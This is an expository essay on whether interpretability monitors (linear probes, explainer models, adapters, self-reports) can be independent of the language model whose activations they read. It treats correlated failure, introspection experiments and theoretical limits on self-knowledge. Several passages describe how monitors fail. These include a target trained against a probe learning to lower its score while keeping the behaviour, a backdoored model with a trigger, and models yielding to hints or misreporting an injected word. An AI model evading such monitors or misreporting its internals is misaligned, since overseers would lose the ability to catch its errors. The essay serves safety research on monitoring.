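# Can a monitor be independent of the model whose internals it reads?

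## What reads a model's internals, and what exactly does it read?

In AI safety, a monitor is a tool that checks an AI system for errors or unwanted behaviour. Some monitors use only a model's input and output text. Others use the model's internals, the numbers it computes in between, and monitors of this kind belong to interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A monitor that uses internals often shares parts with the model it checks. It may be a small classifier fitted to the model's internals, a copy of the model retrained to describe them, or the model itself, answering questions about its own states. A fault in the model could then also be a fault in the monitor, so it matters how independent the two are. The model under study is the *target model*, and a *reader* is anything that produces a description of it from its internals.

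### Weights, activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights, that list has 4,096 entries. The *weights* are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input. The *activations* are the numbers the network computes from a particular input. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the long lists of numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out.

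The computation runs through a stack of layers, each with two components. An attention module moves information between token positions, so that the vector above the word "it" can take up something from the noun that "it" refers to. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither component replaces the vector; each adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer ℓ as

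h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the vector after the attention module has made its addition. (They leave out some rescaling steps.) The vector at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. This running sum is the *residual stream*, a way of looking at transformers that the survey credits to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

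Each activation is identified by its layer and token position, and what a reader can find depends on which layers and positions its designers chose. In typical chat models, attention runs only from later positions to earlier ones, so the activation at the third word of a prompt contains no information from the tenth.

### A hint that may or may not have mattered

People want to read a model's internals because the text it writes may not show why it answered as it did. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In the standard example of the problem, described in *Thought Branches* (2025), a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question shifts the model's answers even when the written reasoning never mentions the hint. The hint can be as plain as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by a letter, as in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really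 Not Explainability?* (2025). That paper argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, so the omission alone doesn't settle whether the reasoning is faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than others.

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, turned the hint into a test that suits every kind of reader, because the right answer comes from outside all of them. They took stories from online forums in which people ask whether they were in the wrong, and put each story to a model twice. One prompt was neutral, while the other added a hint from the user in favour of one of two answers. The model had to reply with a single token and no written reasoning. If q* is the hinted answer, q_c the reply to the neutral prompt and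 q the reply to the hinted one, the label is

y = 1 if q_c ≠ q* and q = q*, and y = 0 otherwise.

The researchers dropped the runs in which the model did not give the hinted answer. The remaining runs look alike from outside, because in each one the user hinted at an answer and the model gave it. Here y = 1 means the hint changed the model's answer, and y = 0 means the model gave the same answer without the hint. A reader receives only the hinted run and has to tell which happened.

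An operator could settle a single case by running the model again without the hint, but only if they know which words to remove. Readers matter most when nobody knows this or a second run costs too much. The label records only that the hint changed the behaviour, not how it did so inside the model.

### The linear probe and its score

The simplest reader is a *linear probe*. It takes one activation vector h and computes

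p = sigmoid(w·h + b).

Here w is a list of numbers as long as h, w·h is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. The output p estimates the probability that some property holds, here that the hint changed the answer. To train the probe, researchers collect activations from many runs with known labels y (1 if the property holds, 0 if not) and adjust w and b to minimize the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which is large when the probe is confident and wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, training fits 4,097 numbers and leaves the target's own weights unchanged.

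Researchers then test the probe on runs that they kept out of training, and usually report an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of true cases caught against the false-alarm rate as the alarm threshold moves. The AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher p to a randomly chosen run in which the hint changed the answer than to a randomly chosen run in which it did not. Three changed runs and two unchanged ones make six such pairs, so a probe that orders five of them correctly scores 0.83. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. The AUROC suits comparisons between readers because it needs no threshold and does not depend on how common the positive cases are. It is less useful for running an alarm, because it averages over false-alarm rates that nobody would accept in practice.

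A high AUROC shows that the information is present in the activations but, as Barez and colleagues stress, not that the model uses it. Later layers may ignore the information, or the probe may have learned something that only correlates with the property. One safeguard is a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe.

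If a monitor only has to detect a behavior, it may be enough for the relevant information to be present in the model's activations. The survey describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model with a planted backdoor, which behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. They computed a direction as the difference between the model's average activations on paired "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. None of these pairs contained the trigger, yet the direction separated triggered runs from normal ones with an AUROC above 0.99.

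### Five readers, from the farthest to the nearest

The reader furthest from the target is a probe on another model's activations. A second model processes the same text, and researchers train the probe to predict from that model's vectors what the target did. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) built such probes for the related task of predicting whether the target will answer a question correctly, for instance using Llama's vectors to predict Qwen's successes. In the hint case, the second model would process the forum story, the hint and the answer. The probe receives nothing from the target's internals, so its correct predictions must come from the text and from similarities between the two models. It is therefore a reader only in a loose sense, and is useful as a baseline.

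A probe on the target's own activations differs from that baseline only in which model h comes from. Ashuach and colleagues took the vector at the question's last token from every fifth layer and fitted the same kind of logistic regression for each model. A gap in AUROC therefore suggests a difference in the target's own vectors, but it could also arise because one model represents text better in general.

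A probe answers only the question it was fitted to answer. An *explainer* is a language model that receives activations and responds in words. If the explainer and the target are different models, the target's vectors need translating, because separately trained models may represent information along different directions and their vectors may differ in number of entries. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained a matrix that maps the target's vectors into the explainer's space, and inserted the result where the explainer would normally have the vector for an input word. One of their explainers, Llama-3.1-70B, is almost nine times the size of its target, Llama-3.1-8B. Their tasks include a close version of the hint question, in which the explainer predicts whether deleting "Hint: B" from the prompt would change the target's answer,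 and to what.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the target model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other reconstructs the activation from the description alone, and training rewards descriptions that bring the reconstruction close to the original. The reward does not require the description to be true, and some of what the verbalizer writes is invented. For a couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, it quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the prompt.

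Researchers can attach an adapter, a set of small trainable matrices beside the target's frozen weights, instead of retraining a whole copy. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained adapters to answer free-form questions about activations. The prompt to such an oracle contains a layer number, placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether a review is positive. The researchers rescale the target's activations to match the size of the vectors at the placeholders, then add them to those vectors after the second layer. One could ask the oracle directly whether the user's suggestion had changed the answer.

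Oldfield and colleagues place the adapter closer to the original computation. The target model finishes its run with its ordinary weights, and then a special marker token and the question about the hint follow. From the marker on, each adapted weight matrix W becomes W + (α/R)BA, where B and A are the trained matrices, R is their rank (a low rank keeps them small) and α sets their strength. Through attention, the adapted model can draw on the stored results of the run at every layer and position, whereas an oracle gets only selected vectors. On the hint task, these adapters reach AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 across four models.

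The monitor closest to the target is the target itself, with its weights unchanged, answering questions in ordinary text. Its answer is a *self-report*. Belinda Li's *Introspective Interpretability* gives an example in which a model diagnoses acid reflux and the user asks what influenced the diagnosis. If the model tends to follow users' suggestions against the clinical evidence, an accurate self-report would list the user's suggestion as an influence, but there is no guarantee that a current model would mention it.

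A self-report may also leave out information that the activations hold. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B with questions about attributes such as a writer's native language, in 32 phrasings. The model was given either the writer's text or a verbalizer's descriptions of four to eight activations from that text, and it was more accurate with the descriptions under almost every phrasing. The verbalizer had training that the plain model lacked, so the gap may not come entirely from knowledge that the plain model had but didn't state.

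### Three senses of "reading the same weights"

The phrase "read the same weights as the target" has three meanings when applied to a copy, an adapter and a probe, and the monitor's relationship to the target is quite different under each.

A reader of a model's internals, in the literal sense, takes the weights themselves as data. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) covers research that treats a trained network's parameters as objects to analyse, compress or generate. According to *WeightCLIP* (2026), early work of this kind predicted a network's accuracy directly from its weights. *WeightBench* (2026) tests how well general-purpose language models inspect and alter the parameters of other networks. A reader cannot tell from the weights alone whether the hint changed a particular run, because the weights are identical in the run it changed and the run it did not. At most, the reader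 could infer a general tendency to follow hints. To judge one run, the reader would also need the prompt and would have to work out what the weights do with it.

A reader can also take activations that the target's weights produced, or it can run on those weights itself. Copies, adapters and self-reports run on the target's weights, and are together called *self-probing*. None of the five readers takes the weights as data. A probe on the target's own activations takes activations that the weights produced, and a separate explainer usually does too. A copy, an adapter or the target itself usually takes those activations and also runs on the weights. A probe on another model's activations does neither.

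| Reader | Takes in the target's activations | Runs on the target's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on another model's activations | No | No |
| Probe on the target's own activations | Yes | No, only on its own w and b |
| Separate explainer | Usually, through a learned translation | No |
| Copy or adapter | Usually | Yes, with changes from further training |
| Target asked in words | Those of the conversation so far, through attention | Yes, unchanged |

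The hint test is an exception covered by the "usually" in the table. To ask what would happen without "Hint: B", Li and colleagues give the explainer the prompt as text and no activations. A separate explainer then has only the words. A copy of the target has the same words, but it processes them with weights close to the target's and so computes similar activations. How close the weights are depends on the training. An adapter that can be switched off leaves the original weights intact, whereas full retraining changes all of them, and Li and colleagues concede that a retrained copy describing the original model is not explaining itself in the strictest sense.

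## In which senses can a monitor depend on what it monitors?

Copies, adapters and probes differ in how much of the target model they contain, but a monitor can also depend on its target in other ways. The list below gives five relations separate names, because a monitor can have one and lack another. The *state* there is whatever the monitor should report, such as whether a hint changed the model's answer.

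- *Tracking*: the state causes the report, so a different state would have led to a different report.
- *Shared computation*: the reader runs on the target's weights, or on weights close to them.
- *Shared failure*: the reader tends to be wrong on the same cases as the target.
- *Training dependence*: training fitted the reader to the target, the target to the reader, or both.
- *Reactivity*: reading the state changes it.

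Tracking makes a report informative, and shared failure undermines a check. Shared computation, training dependence and reactivity are facts about how people build and use a monitor. They matter to the extent that they weaken tracking or cause shared failure.

### Why a monitor needs tracking

A monitor can help detect a model's errors only if its alarms depend statistically on those errors. Under the usual definition, which Knight and Leveson give in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, two events are independent if the occurrence of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Suppose a model answers wrongly on 10% of its runs, and a monitor's alarm is independent of these errors, as it would be if a coin toss decided each alarm. The alarm is then as likely on a right answer as on a wrong one, and the monitor's AUROC is 0.5.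 When the alarm sounds, the chance that the answer is wrong is still 10%, so the operator has learned nothing.

A useful monitor's verdicts must therefore depend on the state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls this "grounding" and makes it a condition for introspection. If the internal state had been different, the description would have changed with it. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly requires a causal process that links the state to the report. Accuracy is a weaker condition, because a report can be true without depending on the state. In Lindsey's example, a model truthfully calls itself a transformer-based language model because it learned the phrase in training. It would probably keep using the phrase if someone moved its weights into another architecture.

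To test for tracking, researchers can hold the text fixed and change only the internals. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three models a prompt with ten labelled positions. On some runs they used concept injection, adding a vector for a concept to the activations at one position, and on others they changed nothing. The model had to name the altered position or answer "none", and only its first output token counted, so it could not pick up clues from its own writing. Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, the models named the right one in 44% to 66% of injected runs, compared with 10% for guessing. Random vectors of the same size left accuracy below chance, so a disturbance of the right strength was not enough. The test used favourable concepts, the 300 that each model had located best in earlier trials. Still, the text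 was identical in every run, so only a difference in the activations could have changed the answer.

A model's reports about its *sampling temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each next token, fail to track that setting. An early result suggested that a model could name its own temperature. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compared such reports with guesses by the same model and by other models, all working from the prompt and the generated sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the reports followed the style of the text, not the temperature. They could look right because style and temperature often go together, but when a prompt asks for a wild sentence and the temperature is low, the report matches the style. This is unsurprising because the temperature acts after the network has scored the possible next tokens,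 so it can affect later computation only through the tokens it helped to pick.

### The probability that both are wrong

To be independent in any useful sense, a monitor needs verdicts that depend on the model's state and errors that do not depend on the model's errors. For example, a checker that misjudges 10% of answers, whether they are right or wrong, flags 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If the model errs on 10% of runs, a flag raises the probability of an error from 10% to 50%. The checker's verdicts depend strongly on whether the answer is right, but its mistakes are uncorrelated with the model's.

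To see what happens when the mistakes do correlate, let M be 1 when the model is wrong and 0 otherwise, and let C be 1 when the checker is wrong and 0 otherwise. Their averages are the error rates p and q. The product MC is 1 only when both are wrong, so its average is the probability of a joint error. The covariance of M and C is by definition the average of MC minus pq. It follows, as a proof in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) spells out, that the probability of a joint error is pq plus the covariance. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, √(p(1−p)) and √(q(1−q)), gives the correlation r, and so

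P(both wrong) = pq + r·√(p(1−p)q(1−q)).

If p = q = 0.1, then pq is 0.01 and the square-root term is 0.09, so the joint error is 0.01 + 0.09r.

| Error correlation r | Both wrong | Model's errors that the checker misses | False alarms, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 0% |

The checker is right on 90% of runs in every row, so an operator can't tell from its accuracy alone how many errors it will catch. At r = 1 it is wrong exactly when the model is wrong, which means it calls every answer right and never raises the alarm. Complete shared failure is the same defect here as a complete lack of tracking, because the checker gives the same verdict whether the answer is right or wrong.

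*Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) measures the shared errors of two classifiers as a covariance, and gives 0.24 for two classifiers that are each right 60% of the time and always err together. The covariance term has the same value at r = 1 and p = q = 0.4, since 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

The possible values of r depend on the error rates. A joint error cannot be more common than the rarer of the two errors, so if the model errs on 10% of runs and the checker on 20%, r can be at most about 0.67. At that value the checker misses all of the model's errors, so a moderate-looking r can mean the worst possible overlap. If two parties each err on 10% of runs but never on the same run, r is about −0.11, the lowest value possible at those rates.

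### Why separate weights do not rule out shared failure

Engineers met this problem long before language models. One way to make software reliable is to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote. If the versions fail independently, a majority should rarely be wrong. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate work does not deliver this. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Two versions chosen separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², and the average over all inputs is

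E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The term (E[θ])² is the probability expected under independence. The excess is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins that don't influence each other. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the condition is picked at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected under independence.

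By the same reasoning, two models that share no weights can produce the middle row of the table above. Suppose 73% of questions are easy enough that no model gets them wrong, and two separately built models each have an independent 37% chance of error on each of the rest. Each model then errs on about 10% of all questions, and both err on 0.27 × 0.37², or about 3.7%. In an example with an invented but plausible spread of difficulty, Eckhardt and Lee found that a majority vote would need seventeen versions to reach the failure rate that five would reach if they failed independently.

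Knight and Leveson tested the assumption on 27 students' programs for a simplified missile-defence problem. More than one program failed on 1,255 of a million test inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently at their individual rates. Four programmers, for instance, had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results at limited numerical precision. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Of the 158 pairs in which the programs came from different agent systems and both had some failures, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs, a correlation of 1. Many of the programs computed the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle enclosing them. Training on overlapping text is one possible explanation.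 These programs were written to one specification, so their correlations cannot be applied to a monitor and its target, but they do show that separately built programs can fail on exactly the same inputs.

If two methods find different inputs hard, the excess term becomes the covariance of their two difficulty functions, which *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) points out can be negative. Suppose one coin has tails probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 under the two conditions and the other has 0.6 and 0.4. Both then land tails with probability 0.24, less than independence predicts. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, also note that deliberately different designs may do better than independent ones, although they find that code from language models does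 not eliminate correlated failures. So what matters is whether the two parties respond differently to the conditions that cause errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about redundancy, that parts which respond identically under those conditions do not back each other up.

A bad input can make reviewers fail together, just as a hard one can. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated groups of three reviewers, where a group failed if at least two members did. A fault in what all the reviewers observed raised the group's failure rate from 0.4% to 99.6%. With the fault present, two of the reviewers failed on 92.7% and 95.8% of cases and failed together on 88.4%, almost exactly the product of their separate rates. The simulation made the reviewers independent apart from the common fault, so that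 fault caused all of the correlation. A target's activations can also carry a shared fault. If an early layer misreads a negation in the prompt, the mistake passes to the target's answer and to any probe or explainer that takes its vectors from later layers, regardless of which weights the probe or explainer uses.

Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single coefficient could capture the overlap, because the chance of a joint failure varies with the input. A monitor might have a low r on ordinary traffic, and so a low average r, but a high r on the rare inputs that an operator installed it for.

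### Why shared computation does not entail shared failure

A monitor that runs on the target's weights may rely on the mechanism whose faults it is supposed to reveal. This is *functional dependence*. It is narrower than shared computation because a network contains many mechanisms, and two tasks can use different ones or use the same one with different results.

In the hint test, the target judges a story, while the reader judges whether the hint influenced the target. An error in one judgment doesn't imply an error in the other. The near-perfect scores of Oldfield and colleagues' adapters support this. If the adapters had failed on the runs where the target yielded to the hint, they would have ranked those runs low, and their AUROCs would have been at or below chance.

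A mechanism can also fail when another part of the network has worked correctly. An attention module consists of several *heads*, which move information separately. In the injection experiment, Zou and colleagues found two small groups of heads with different roles. "Gate heads" in the middle layers influence whether the model reports any change at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer help select the position it names. The researchers then reset the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection. This suppressed reports of a position, so the model answered incorrectly even when the router heads still supplied the location. A reader running on the same weights could in principle recover the position from the router heads, provided it did not rely on the suppressed gate heads to produce its own answer.

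This result supports the possibility but provides little evidence of how often it occurs. Shared weights give a fault more ways to affect both the monitor and its target, and a copy that repeats the target's task on the same text is likely to repeat many of its mistakes. The overlap in mistakes has to be measured for each task and monitor, and some designs reduce it.

### Four hard cases

| Case | Tracking | Shared computation | Shared failure | Training dependence | Reactivity |
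|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thermometer that warms the room | Yes | No | Does not apply | No | Yes |
| A frozen linear probe | Yes for its direction, perhaps for the property | No | Possible | Probe fitted to target | No |
| A copy of the model reading a saved run | Yes, if the record holds the state | Yes | Possible | Only if trained as a reader | No |
| The model asked one turn later | Sometimes | Yes | Possible | Further training changes both | Not for earlier activations |

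A room at 20 °C might warm to 20.5 °C because of the thermometer's own heat. A reading of 20.5 °C is then correct for the room now, but not for the room before the thermometer warmed it. The reading still tracks the room's temperature, since a colder room would give a lower reading, and anyone who knows the size of the effect can subtract it. A room makes no errors, so shared failure is possible only when the thermometer checks something that can be wrong, such as a thermostat. If both use the same sensor, an error in that sensor will make both wrong.

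A frozen linear probe has fixed weights w and a fixed bias b. Computing w·h doesn't change h, so the probe is not reactive. *Artificial Consciousness and Security* (Powell, 2019) similarly describes debuggers as letting people inspect a running program without changing its steps or the values of its variables. The probe's score always follows the activations along the direction w but, as with any probe, may not follow the property. Training dependence runs one way here, from the target to the probe, so the probe can become outdated if developers retrain the target, because the property may move to another direction while w stays the same. If they also train the target to keep the probe's score low, the dependence runs both ways. The target could then learn to lower the score without losing the behaviour, and the probe would miss the cases it was meant to catch.

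When a copy reads a saved run, the target has already finished, so the copy cannot alter what it reads. Powell suggests a related approach for ordinary programs, which can archive their past states and check them after a delay. Tracking depends on what the record contains. If it includes the activations, the copy can in principle detect a vector that someone injected during the run. If it contains only the text, the copy computes new activations without that vector and can learn of the injection only through any effect on the words. The copy shares the target's weights in both cases, so shared computation guarantees neither tracking nor its absence. An unmodified copy needs no training dependence beyond the two models' common origin. Training the copy to read leaves the original unchanged, so the labels that describe the original's behaviour remain valid.

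Training a model to describe itself makes those labels less stable. Li points out that the training may change the behaviour the labels describe, so developers have to regenerate the labels or hope the shift is small. Training could also disrupt the mechanism that produces the self-reports. So when people question a model one turn later, they are relying on a reader that any further training would change along with its target.

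A model's answer to a later question can still depend on its earlier activations. Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1, a model from Anthropic, for the word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but put a random word such as "bread" into its reply. In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say this word, and it usually answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey added a vector for the word to the activations on the original sentence, the model more often claimed that it had meant the word. Adding the vector on the later question did not have this effect, so the answer depended on activations from before the reply. The claim was still false, because the model had not chosen the word. A report can therefore depend on part of an earlier state and still mislead about where the words came from.

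Since each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the later question does not alter the earlier activations. It does alter the rest of the conversation, and a question announced in advance could alter the run itself. In another experiment, Lindsey told models to think about a given word, such as "aquariums", while writing an unrelated sentence. Their activations on the sentence moved towards the vector for that word. Telling them not to think about the word had a weaker effect, but often still left the activations closer to the vector than the baseline. These were instructions rather than a monitor's questions, but both are text in the prompt and so affect the activations. An operator who wants to know how a model behaves without a monitor therefore has reason to ask the question after the run.

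## What can a system know about itself in principle?

When an operator questions a model after a run, the answer can depend only on those earlier activations that the model's architecture carries forward. This limits what the model can know about itself, and general theorems about programs, observers and physical systems set further limits.

### Which earlier activations a later token can use

In a standard transformer, layer ℓ starts from the vectors that layer ℓ−1 produced. Its attention module takes information from those vectors at the current token and all earlier tokens, but it has no access to anything that layer ℓ or a deeper layer computed at an earlier token.

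Let h_k(s) be the vector at token s after layer k. At any later token, the first layer that can use h_k(s) is layer k+1. Going through the tokens in between doesn't let a lower layer use it, because information moves between tokens only inside an attention module and comes out one layer higher. In a model with L layers, h_k(s) therefore gets at most L − k layers of further processing before the model picks its next token. For the last layer, L − k is zero, so its vector affects later tokens only through the token that the model picks from it and adds to the text.

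In a model with four layers, this gives:

| Vector at the earlier token | Layers that can use it at a later token |
|---|---|
| Starting vector | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| After layer 1 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| After layer 2 | 3 and 4 |
| After layer 3 | 4 |
| After layer 4 | None, except through the chosen token |

Suppose that in a four-layer model, the effect of a hint first appears after layer 3, at the token where the model produced its answer. When a user later asks about the hint, only layer 4 can read that effect, and the same layer must also turn it into a "yes" or "no". If the effect first appears after layer 1, three layers can process it. If it first appears after layer 4, later tokens receive only the answer.

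A token can carry much less information than the vector the model computes it from. Llama-3.1-8B picks each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so a token holds at most 17 bits. The vector has 4,096 entries, which take up 65,536 bits at the usual 16 bits each. If someone else writes the reply, as Lindsey did with the word "bread", even the token's 17 bits don't come from the model's last layer.

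These limits are less severe if earlier layers already hold most of what the last layer contains. The model can also recompute similar values from the old text at the later token, although it would miss any change that someone made to the original activations. A design that fed the last layer's whole vector back into the first layer would remove the limit.

### Why the weights are never an input

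A layer multiplies the incoming vector h by a matrix of weights W and passes on the product. W is part of the function that the layer applies to h, and no layer receives W as data. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) similarly describes the value of each connection in a neural network as available only to that connection, and only for carrying out its operation.

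Every answer a model gives depends on its weights, since other weights would have produced other answers. But multiplying one vector by a weight matrix shows only what the matrix does to that vector. Working out a matrix with 4,096 columns this way requires the results for 4,096 linearly independent vectors. A model would have to run these tests on itself and keep the results, as an outside experimenter would.

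Llama also couldn't read all eight billion of its weights in one prompt. One token from its vocabulary can encode a 16-bit weight, so the full list would take eight billion tokens, which is 8,000 times a context (the text a model can process at once) of a million tokens. Rounding the weights to 4 bits and packing four into each token would still fill 2,000 such contexts. The model could read the list in pieces or run a program on the file, but it would then have no advantage over any other reader of that file.

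Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, distinguish three kinds of introspection. *Policy introspection* concerns a model's behaviour, such as the second word of the reply it would give. *Activation introspection* concerns the representations active in the current run, and *weight introspection* concerns how the parameters shape the computation in general. They compare weight introspection to a person knowing that they are bad at names. They tested only policy introspection, and considered the other two kinds very limited even in large models.

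A model's introspection is limited because the order of its layers restricts which activations each layer can read, and because none of its inputs contain its weights. The model may still describe its general tendencies correctly, because training can teach it facts about itself, just as people can learn that they are bad at names without inspecting their neurons.

### A program can obtain its own code

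A program can in principle have a complete description of itself, as Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 with his recursion theorem. Let F be any computable procedure that takes a program's code and an input, such as one that counts the instructions in the code or prints the code. According to the theorem, there is a program with some code e that returns F(e, x) for every input x, and so applies F to its own code.

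The proof constructs such a program. Write [q](x) for the result of running the program with code q on input x. For any code q, let d(q) be the code of a program that takes x and runs q on the pair (q, x). Producing d(q) is mechanical, as it only requires adding q to a fixed piece of text. Now let p be the code of a program that takes a pair (q, x) and computes F(d(q), x), and set e = d(p). Then

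[e](x) = [p](p, x) = F(d(p), x) = F(e, x).

The program rebuilds its code from a part that it carries, so it needs no endless series of descriptions within descriptions.

The theorem assumes enough memory to write out the code. It proves only that a suitable program exists, and training does not normally build this construction into a network. The theorem therefore removes a supposed logical obstacle to self-description, but gives no reason to expect that a given language model can describe its own weights.

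### Predictions that defeat themselves

Even a program that has its own code may be unable to predict what it will do. Suppose a system has to choose 0 or 1. It first receives a prediction p of its choice and then chooses 1 − p. A correct prediction would have to satisfy p = 1 − p, and neither 0 nor 1 does. This is a *diagonal argument*, and it works only because the prediction feeds back into the choice. A choice between two options can depend on a prediction in four ways:

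| Rule | Choice if p = 0 | Choice if p = 1 | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Do as predicted | 0 | 1 | Both |
| Do the opposite | 1 | 0 | None |

If a system never receives a prediction of its choice, it can't change the choice in response, so a correct prediction exists, even if it is hard to find. In one test by Naphade and colleagues, a model predicts a particular word of its answer in one run and gives the answer in a separate run. The diagonal argument does not apply here because the answering run never receives the prediction.

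A probabilistic prediction can be correct even when the system receives it before choosing. Let p be the announced probability that the system will choose 1, and g(p) the actual probability once the system has received the announcement. If g is continuous, then g(p) = p for at least one p, because g(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1 and must therefore equal zero somewhere. If the system becomes less likely to choose 1 as the announced probability rises, with g(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p, the correct prediction is 50%, which is of little use to an operator.

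The proof of Alan Turing's halting theorem uses a similar reversal. The theorem is that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Powell infers that a process cannot in general determine whether it is stuck in an endless loop. The proof sketched in *Artificial Consciousness and Security* leaves out the reversal, so it does not reach a contradiction. The theorem covers programs that may run for any length of time. It does not restrict a transformer in the same way, because a transformer runs through a fixed number of layers for each token, and operators normally cap the number of tokens.

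*Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (Svozil, 2016) relates such limits to a generalized version of Cantor's theorem, which suggests that a system with more than one property cannot express all of its own properties. For example, a system with three states has 2³ = 8 yes/no properties, because each property corresponds to a set of states. If each state expresses one property, the system can express at most three of the eight. It always leaves out the property of being a state that lacks the property it expresses. The system therefore cannot describe itself completely, but this gives no reason to think that having followed a hint is among the properties it leaves out.

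### Telling every state apart from inside

In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, Breuer (1995) showed that an observer contained in a system cannot distinguish all of that system's present states. The result applies to classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or at random.

A simple machine illustrates the problem, though it does not replace Breuer's general proof. Suppose the machine has ten on/off switches, two of which serve as its display. It has 1,024 possible states but only four possible displays, so each display is compatible with 256 states. A larger display would leave fewer possible states, but more than one would remain as long as any switch was outside the display.

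Ordinary programs have a related limit. Powell notes that a program checking its own registers, the small stores that hold the values it is working with, cannot read the current values of the registers it is using to do the checking. Svozil adds that observers inside a system must interact with what they observe and so alter it, although questioning a transformer after a run does not change the activations from that run.

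A monitor rarely has to distinguish all present states. To report whether a hint changed an answer, it only has to sort runs into two groups. The event is also over by the time someone asks, and the system may have a record of it. Breuer's theorem doesn't rule out a correct report of this kind.

### Devices that cannot infer their own conclusions

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) defines an *inference device* broadly enough to cover observation, prediction and memory. A device consists of two functions of u, where u is one complete possible history of the universe. The *setup* X(u) describes the device's configuration and the question put to it. The *conclusion* Y(u) is the device's answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. The device can infer a quantity if, for every value the quantity can take, there is a setup for which the device correctly answers "Does the quantity have this value?"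 in every possible history that contains that setup.

Now suppose the quantity is the device's own conclusion. To answer "Is your answer no?" correctly, the device would need Y = −Y, which neither 1 nor −1 satisfies. So no device can infer itself. Wolpert shows that for every device there is some yes/no question it cannot be guaranteed to answer correctly. This is true even if the device answers after the event, and even if someone has loaded the correct answer into it beforehand. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) explains that such limits follow from the definition of a device alone, and would hold even for computers more powerful than any Turing machine.

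Wolpert also proves that two devices cannot infer each other if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Suppose a monitor could infer a model's conclusion and the model could infer the monitor's. Some setup of the monitor would then guarantee that the two conclusions are equal, and some setup of the model would guarantee that they are opposite. Both setups occur together in at least one history, where the conclusions would have to be both equal and opposite, which is a contradiction. If the setup of one device restricts the setup of the other, this argument fails and mutual inference is possible.

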